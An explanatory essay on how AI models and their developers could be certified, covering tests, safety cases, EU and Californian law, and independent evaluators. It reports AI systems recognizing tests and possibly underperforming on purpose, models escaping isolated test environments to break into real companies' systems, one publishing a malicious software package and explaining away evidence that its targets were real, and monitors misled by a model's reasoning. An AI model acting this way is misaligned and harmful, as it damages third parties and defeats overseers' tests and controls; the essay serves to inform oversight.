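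The Model Spec is harder to satisfy, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic's models were that much better behaved. When Rhodes and Singer tested the Claude models on OpenAI's firm rules, the models broke the rules in 19% to 20% of prompts. GPT-4o also predates the version of the Model Spec used in the test by 16 months. GPT-5.5, which came out after that version, did better on a smaller set of prompts, with violations in 32% compared with 42% for GPT-4o. The Claude models were still lower, at 22% and 23%.

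An earlier study, *SpecEval* (2025), used each developer's own model to grade that developer's models against its published guidelines. Anthropic's models scored 0.82 out of 1, OpenAI's 0.76 and Google's 0.64. Both studies suggest that a published specification is a better guide to a developer's aims than to its model's behavior.

A model's measured violation rate can depend heavily on the grader, which is a problem for certification. When Rhodes and Singer had two other models regrade a sample of the answers, GPT-4o's violation rate on OpenAI's firm rules was 22.5% with one and 42.5% with the other, compared with 35% from the original grader. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a buyer could still use it to choose between them. But certification needs a pass mark, and with a limit of 30%, GPT-4o would have passed with one grader and failed with the other two. A regulator would have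 to specify which grader to use and check it against human experts.

Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules, including some about the most harmful requests, because testing them would have meant asking for content that the providers prohibit. Their extraction also tended to drop qualifications from the rules, which made the models look less compliant than they were.

Even perfect compliance with a developer's specification would not show that a model is safe. Khlaaf distinguishes between meeting a requirement and preventing harm, and a system can meet its requirements and still cause harm, as the 737 MAX did. A developer that writes its own standard can also relax it. The specifications are therefore most useful for checking whether developers keep their promises, and a regulator would need to add its own rules.

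### A boundary for each application

A driverless car has an operational design domain (ODD), so testers can leave out snow if the car never drives in it. A general-purpose model has no such limit. Khlaaf, a safety engineer then writing for the security company Trail of Bits, argued that this makes evaluating its safety intractable because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. Aviation authorities don't certify "generic" vehicles for every purpose, and she saw no reason to certify the AI equivalent.

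Khlaaf instead proposed an ODD and a separate risk assessment for each application. Assessors would describe the application in five categories and look for hazards that arise when they combine. For a prescription service, the entries might look like this:

| Category | Example for a refill service |
|---|---|
| Application | Renewing listed drugs for adults with stable conditions |
| Users and other people involved | Patients without medical training, and a doctor on call |
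| Vector, the part of the system where harm can start | A text box in which a patient can type the wrong dose |
| Protected characteristics | Age, pregnancy, disability and language |
| Assets | Medical records |

A tester could combine the second, third and fourth rows into a test in which a pregnant patient describes her dose in Spanish and gets the units wrong. Without the boundary, the tester would have little reason to try that case before millions of others. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* makes a similar proposal for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, and borrows both ODDs and behavioral competencies from automated driving.

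This is the best available answer to the problem of unlimited uses, but it certifies a product rather than the model inside it. If 500 companies build on the same model, they need 500 assessments, and an update to the model could affect all of them.

The boundary is also harder to enforce than a car's. A robotaxi can be programmed not to drive outside its mapped area, but a patient can type anything into a refill service, including that her chest hurts. The service has to detect that this is outside its scope and send her to a person, so testers have to try requests from outside the ODD as well as inside it. The proposal does little about deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to misuse the underlying model will ignore the ODD.

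### Exams that assume a human candidate

Once a regulator has chosen an application, the obvious exam is often one that people already take, but it can miss basic failures in an AI model because it doesn't test skills that every human candidate has. For example, an exam for pharmacists doesn't check whether the candidate can count the tablets in a photograph.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) tests abilities of this kind with 2,876 short questions about images, covering skills such as reading text and following an object. Its designers chose unambiguous questions that ordinary people reliably answer correctly and that a model can't answer from general knowledge. The models they tested showed consistent weaknesses. A regulator who adapts a human exam therefore has to add the skills that its writers never thought to test, but nobody has a complete list of those skills.

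### The same question in other words

A model that can solve a problem is more likely than a person to fail when the problem is reworded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared models' answers to different wordings of the same questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the median model solved 93.8% of the problems in their original wording but only 77.8% in every wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the figures were 70.6% and 46.1%.

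On GSM8K, 18% of the median model's correct answers became wrong under at least one other wording of the question, and 64% of its wrong answers became right. A test that uses only one wording can therefore pass a model that will fail real users, or fail one that has the ability. Testers can fix this fairly easily by rewriting each question several ways, although this requires more runs.

### Models that recognize a test

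Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect an emissions test. A language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it to, since test questions often look different from real requests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability using 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, including both chats and longer coding jobs. The researchers showed the records to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the purpose was to get something done or to measure a model's performance. Because models responded differently to different questions, the researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20.

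The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues report that an earlier study by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts over several steps. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also found that larger models are better at recognizing tests.

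Researchers obtained these scores by explicitly asking models whether they were being tested. The scores don't show how often a model would consider the question unprompted, or whether it would then behave differently. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognizing a test changed the models' safety-related behavior. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

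OpenAI researchers have proposed a partial remedy, which is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write a replacement. The test then looks much more like ordinary use. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognizable each test is alongside its results, which would let a certifier give less weight to the obvious ones. A certifier could also compare test results with a sample of the model's real work.

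### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test that addresses two of these obstacles, missing basic skills and inconsistent answers. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam made up of 136 families of questions, each with a starting question and three variations. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be simple to explain and solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and it had to be surprising for a leading model to fail it.

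The results for the five best of 18 models depend heavily on how one counts:

| What counts as success | Five best models |
|---|---|
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| The model can solve the family when it gets several tries | 100% |
| Right on every try and every variation in the family | 86% on average, from 80.5% to 92.4% |

The models could answer every family of questions (second row), but failed to do so consistently in about one family in seven (third row). Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

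The researchers looked for questions that models get wrong, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general and can't be used to estimate how often they fail in deployment. Searching for such questions is still a reasonable way to design a certification exam, because a certifier wants to find weaknesses.

### What pass mark to use

A certificate of competence should use the third row, because a patient who asks for a refill gets one answer to whatever wording she happens to use. It doesn't help her if the model would have been right on another try.

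The regulator has to set the number of tries beforehand because the requirement is harder to meet with more tries. If a model makes random errors on 1% of tries, it has a 96% chance of getting four in a row right, but only an 85% chance of getting 16 in a row right.

The regulator should also set a separate pass mark for each competency. An average over the whole exam would let good arithmetic make up for poor vision, just as a low overall crash rate can hide a robotaxi's failures around school buses. A developer whose model fails only on images could still apply for a certificate limited to text.

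The tolerable failure rate should depend on the harm a failure would cause. For recognizing a dangerous drug interaction, a regulator might accept at most one failure in 1,000 cases. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 different cases without a failure, by the same formula as for crash-free miles. For suggesting a restaurant, a limit of one in 20 might be enough, which would take 60 cases without a failure. Variations of one question should count as a single case, since a model that fails one may fail them all. A perfect score on 136 families of variations would therefore only support a limit of about 2%. It would also make sense to test clinicians on the same cases before choosing the limit, because they make mistakes too.

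A pass mark this strict requires a nearly perfect answer key. Experts rechecked six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous questions. They concluded that the published scores substantially understated the models' ability. If 1% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will still fail a test that allows no failures. Experts therefore need to check the key before the test and review every failure afterward.

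### Tests for dangerous abilities

Some tests ask whether a model can do something that nobody wants it to do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. A low score is then the reassuring result, which reverses most of the advice above:

| | Test of competence | Test for a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring result | A high score | A low score |
| Tasks to count | Those the model gets right every time | Those it gets right even once |
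| Effect of a badly worded prompt | A capable model looks incompetent | A dangerous model looks harmless |
| What the developer gains from | Bringing out the model's best work | Giving up early |

One model's results on Humanity's First Exam illustrate the difference. Kelly and colleagues found that the least consistent of the 12 models they highlight got only 18.6% of the question families right every time, but could solve at least 98.5% of them given several tries. That model would fail any sensible test of competence, but if the questions had been steps in making a weapon, an evaluator should have treated it as capable of nearly all of them.

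Repeated tries matter because an attacker can often tell when one has worked. If a model writes a working attack program in only 2% of tries, a single test will probably miss the ability, but someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one.

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability. It can include better prompts, software tools, more time to reason, and further training on the task. Weak elicitation makes the score too low. In a study by Li and colleagues, questions that suited one family of models led to underestimates of up to 0.08 in other models' ability to recognize tests. They also cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform. Doing so in a test of competence mainly hurts the developer's chance of getting a certificate, but in a test for a dangerous ability it could lead to the approval of a model that should be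 rejected. A model that recognizes the test has the opportunity to underperform in this way.

A certificate based on a low score on a test for dangerous skills should state how hard the evaluators tried to elicit those skills, including the tools they used, the number of attempts, and whether they trained the model further. The evaluators could also check their methods on a model that someone else has trained to hide a harmless skill. If they can't find that skill, their failure to find a dangerous one in the model being certified is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

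A low score can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because users may later find better prompts or connect it to better tools. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can respond by restricting access. If it has released the parameters publicly, it can't take them back, so before the release, evaluators would need to allow for later improvements in prompts and tools.

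## Certifying the developers of general-purpose AI models

A certifier who can't test every use of a general-purpose model can instead examine the company that made it, and current rules mostly take this approach. A company can get a certificate for the way it manages AI, and European and Californian law require the largest developers to assess and report on the risks of their models. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires a developer to get a safety certificate for a general-purpose model before releasing it.

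### A certificate for the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to control its work on AI. The organization must assess risks, consider how its AI systems could affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organization must justify leaving any of them out. An outside body then audits the management system and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

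An auditor visiting a company that makes a chatbot could ask for the procedure for approving a release, pick three past releases, and check that the right people had reviewed the test results and signed. The auditor would not have to question the chatbot itself. Each company also sets its own objectives and decides which risks it will accept, so two certified developers can release models that behave very differently.

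ISO 42001 is general because it has to suit every kind of organization, including those that only use AI to sort invoices. It therefore contains little about dangers specific to the most capable models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. OpenAI's governance framework cites ISO 42001 as one of the standards that informed its approach to safety risks.

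### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

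The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. Under the code's safety and security chapter, each developer writes a framework for managing four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. For each model, the developer then reports to the Commission's AI Office what it tested, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. This report resembles a safety case, though the code doesn't require the developer to lay it out as claims, arguments and evidence.

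Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need approval before releasing a model, so the system is closer to American self-certification of cars than to European type approval.

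A harmonized standard would give developers more certainty, because those who follow one are legally presumed to comply with the AI Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, and they missed the original 2025 deadline. No harmonized standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet, so their developers rely on the code.

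California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk or require an outside audit. It legally requires developers to keep the commitments they publish, so a developer can limit its obligations by committing to little.

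| Instrument | What it examines | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | How an organization manages its work on AI | A certification body |
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary code | Risk assessments, model tests, documents and incident reports | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's published framework, and whether it follows it | State authorities |
| Safety case (voluntary so far) | The argument that a particular model is safe enough | The developer, and any outsiders it invites |

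OpenAI's governance framework is its compliance document for both laws. It covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk of a model getting around human oversight. That limit matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before the models were released.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. This responsibility doesn't extend to companies that build products on those models. Khlaaf, by contrast, wanted a separate assessment for each application. The two approaches suit different dangers. Only the company running a prescription service can show that the service handles refills properly, but a model's ability to write programs for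 cyberattacks is present in every product built on it.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the main kinds of argument a developer could make. An inability argument claims that the model can't cause the harm, even if someone wants it to. A control argument accepts that it could, and claims that safeguards such as filters, monitors and isolation would prevent it. A trustworthiness argument claims that the model would behave well even when it had the ability and the opportunity to do harm. (They add a fourth, in which people defer to the judgment of AI advisers that have earned it.)

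As models improve, developers can no longer use the first argument and have to rely on the others, which are harder to support. A tester can see a model fail at a task, but a good record in tests is weaker evidence that it will behave well in a new setting.

### An inability argument from claim to evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines how a developer can argue that a model can't give attackers dangerous help with hacking. The developer describes how an attacker could use the model, chooses test tasks that stand in for the steps of the attack, and shows that the model fails them.

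Suppose a company wants to release the parameters of a small model for anyone to download. Users could remove any safeguards, so the company needs an inability argument. It claims that the model would not enable someone without hacking skills to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. (The details and figures are invented.)

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Does it depend on a behavior test? |
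|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the realistic ways to carry out the attack | Records of past attacks and interviews with security experts | No |
| Each of them requires the attacker to spread from one computer to others | The same | No |
| The practice networks are easier to break into than a hospital's | Expert comparison, and the time that professional hackers need for each | Yes, but of people |
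| The model fails to spread through the practice networks | 300 attempts without a success | Yes |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Attempts with better tools, more time and further training | Yes |

The second claim saves the developer a lot of work, because if every attack needs that step and the model can't help with it, the developer doesn't have to show that the model fails at the other steps. But a reviewer could defeat the argument without running a test, by pointing out that a novice can buy a program that performs the step. The developer would then have to test people using the model together with such programs.

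The fourth claim is also weaker than it looks. By the same formula as for crash-free miles, 300 failures in a row give 95% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than about 1% of attempts. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance falls below 5% only if the rate is below about 1 in 2,000, and the developer would need about 5,800 failures in a row to show that with the same confidence. As with variations of one exam question, repeated attempts on the same network add little evidence. If the 300 attempts covered only 40 networks, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model can break into fewer than about 7% of similar networks.

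The argument's structure makes these weaknesses easier to find, but it doesn't replace the tests. If the model recognized the exercise and deliberately underperformed, the last two claims would fail, and so would the conclusion.

### OpenAI's move toward safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behavior as they become more capable.

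OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes four layers of protection: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so the company still judges its own evidence.

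OpenAI's reasoning about the research stage amounts to a control argument. It doesn't yet think it can rely on a model's good behavior alone to prevent harm, so it keeps models in isolated computing environments and monitors them. It tightened these controls after its models got out of an isolated test environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In a later incident, on September 20, a model in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure doesn't include the time before someone gives the order, which was most of the delay in September. OpenAI also now halts the work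 automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. A safety case for this stage would therefore need evidence on how quickly the monitors detect breaches and how many they miss.

### When Claude models broke into real systems

Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude models and has published enough detail to separate mistakes in its procedures from bad behavior by the models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis and disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

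In each test, a model was told to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario, and was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a mistake in test environments that an outside company had built. Anthropic ran the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

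In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers checked by restarting the models partway through the tests and changing the evidence they saw. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented its attack. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that should have stopped them, and had acted recklessly to complete the task.

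| Fault | Kind | What might have found it |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment was open to the internet | Procedure | A check of the network before each run |
| The instructions didn't say which systems the model could attack | Procedure | A review of the instructions |
| Anthropic found the January incident only in August | Procedure | A drill with a planted breach |
| Mythos 5 explained away signs that the systems were real | Behavior | An exercise with conflicting signs |
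| Opus 4.7 attacked a real company without checking that it was allowed to | Behavior | An exercise with a tempting target out of bounds |
| No test before release included such an exercise | Both | A review of the test plan, then the missing test |

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated. But an auditor who accepted that as the whole explanation would have had the network fixed without addressing the behavior, and that would not have been enough. In a separate case reported in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during its own tests, and the model again took unauthorized actions.

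The incidents also weaken any trustworthiness argument for these models. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehavior this severe. When its researchers later recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. They always said first that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do in a real one.

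Control arguments have a related weakness because safeguards can fail together. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. Two monitors that each miss one attack in ten will both miss only one in 100 if their failures are unrelated, but they could both miss one in ten if the same misleading reasoning causes both to fail. A safety case that relies on several safeguards therefore has to show that they don't share a weakness.

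### Auditing without settled practice

An auditor of AI developers has much less to work with than a financial auditor, who can compare a company's accounts with accounting rules that took generations to develop. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most capable models as "nascent." Anthropic says nobody has worked out how to build tests that give a representative picture of how a model will behave in use. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer ran its planned tests, but has no settled rules for checking whether they were the right tests.

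Supporters of audits can reply that good practice won't develop unless people start auditing. The Claude incidents give some support to this view, since Anthropic has added exercises like the ones it had missed, and other developers can copy them. An auditor can also check many well-understood things, such as whether a test network is isolated. For now, such an audit would justify certifying that a developer does what it has promised and has fixed known faults, but not that the model is safe.

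Some developers want governments to help build these standards. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules and two California bills, SB 813 on a system of independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

### Who can do the checking

The people who understand these models best usually work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not hold shares in the company. In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of the company's four assessors,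 along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, so two of the leading developers are relying on the same small organization.

The EU's code already allows for this shortage. It calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but excuses a developer that has searched and can't find qualified ones.

A month before the arrangement began, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

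METR's later work answers part of this criticism, because it includes a finding that an evaluator that merely wanted to please Anthropic would have had no reason to publish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

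The objection about authority still stands. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. But readers can't check the reasoning, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A government evaluator could see the same evidence without publishing it and act on it without the company's consent.

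The access OpenAI gives its assessors has drawn sharper criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access," but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the company has delivered much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

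Access to employees is especially important for auditing a process. More than 100 Cruise employees knew before regulators did that one of the company's robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian. An assessor who is allowed to talk only to approved staff could miss a similar secret, even with full access to the models.

### Who sets the limits, and how late the audit comes

California's law and the EU's code both let developers define the level of ability at which a model becomes too risky. A company under commercial pressure can set that level high, or decide that a model hasn't reached it. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had reached its threshold. Because Anthropic had published the threshold, METR could compare the models with it and disagree in public, but couldn't make Anthropic accept its reading or lower the threshold. A regulator could set minimum thresholds,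 as a road safety agency sets pass marks, though it would have to revise them as tests and models change.

Reviews can also come too late. METR published its review on November 5, just over 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. By then Anthropic had built newer ones. A car regulator faces the same difficulty with software updates, but an AI developer can also use each model to help build the next. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research meant to improve future models, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A review as slow as METR's would finish three months too late to affect that decision.

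Evaluators who already work inside the company can be faster because they don't have to negotiate access and learn the systems each time. METR's assessment of how much AI sped up Anthropic's research in October came out on November 5, the same day as its review of the July models. Another option is to hold the model back until the review is finished, which delays the developer and gives it a reason to cooperate.

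### Amodei's proposals and their critics

In late September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves."

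Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants legislation to go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for a law on the most capable models, which Stanton describes in more detail:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.
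- Embedded evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit, such as a waiting period, would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

The government could block a model's training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process. This would be close to type approval for cars, except that the decision could come before the product existed. Unlike rules that apply only at release, it would also cover tests like those in which the Claude models broke into real systems.

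Licensing the testers would answer SE Gyges's point about authority, because a developer couldn't dismiss them at will. It would not increase the number of qualified people, and the licensing agency would need experts of its own to tell good evaluators from bad ones. Any power to block models would also require a standard for unacceptable risk. Without one, developers could complain, as the car makers did, that approval depends on the judgment of whoever reviews the file.

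Critics have focused on who is making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei agrees in his November essay that self-regulation is not enough, because a single careless company could endanger the public. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for legislators to take advice from people outside the industry, but it doesn't make outside testing a bad idea.

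*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.
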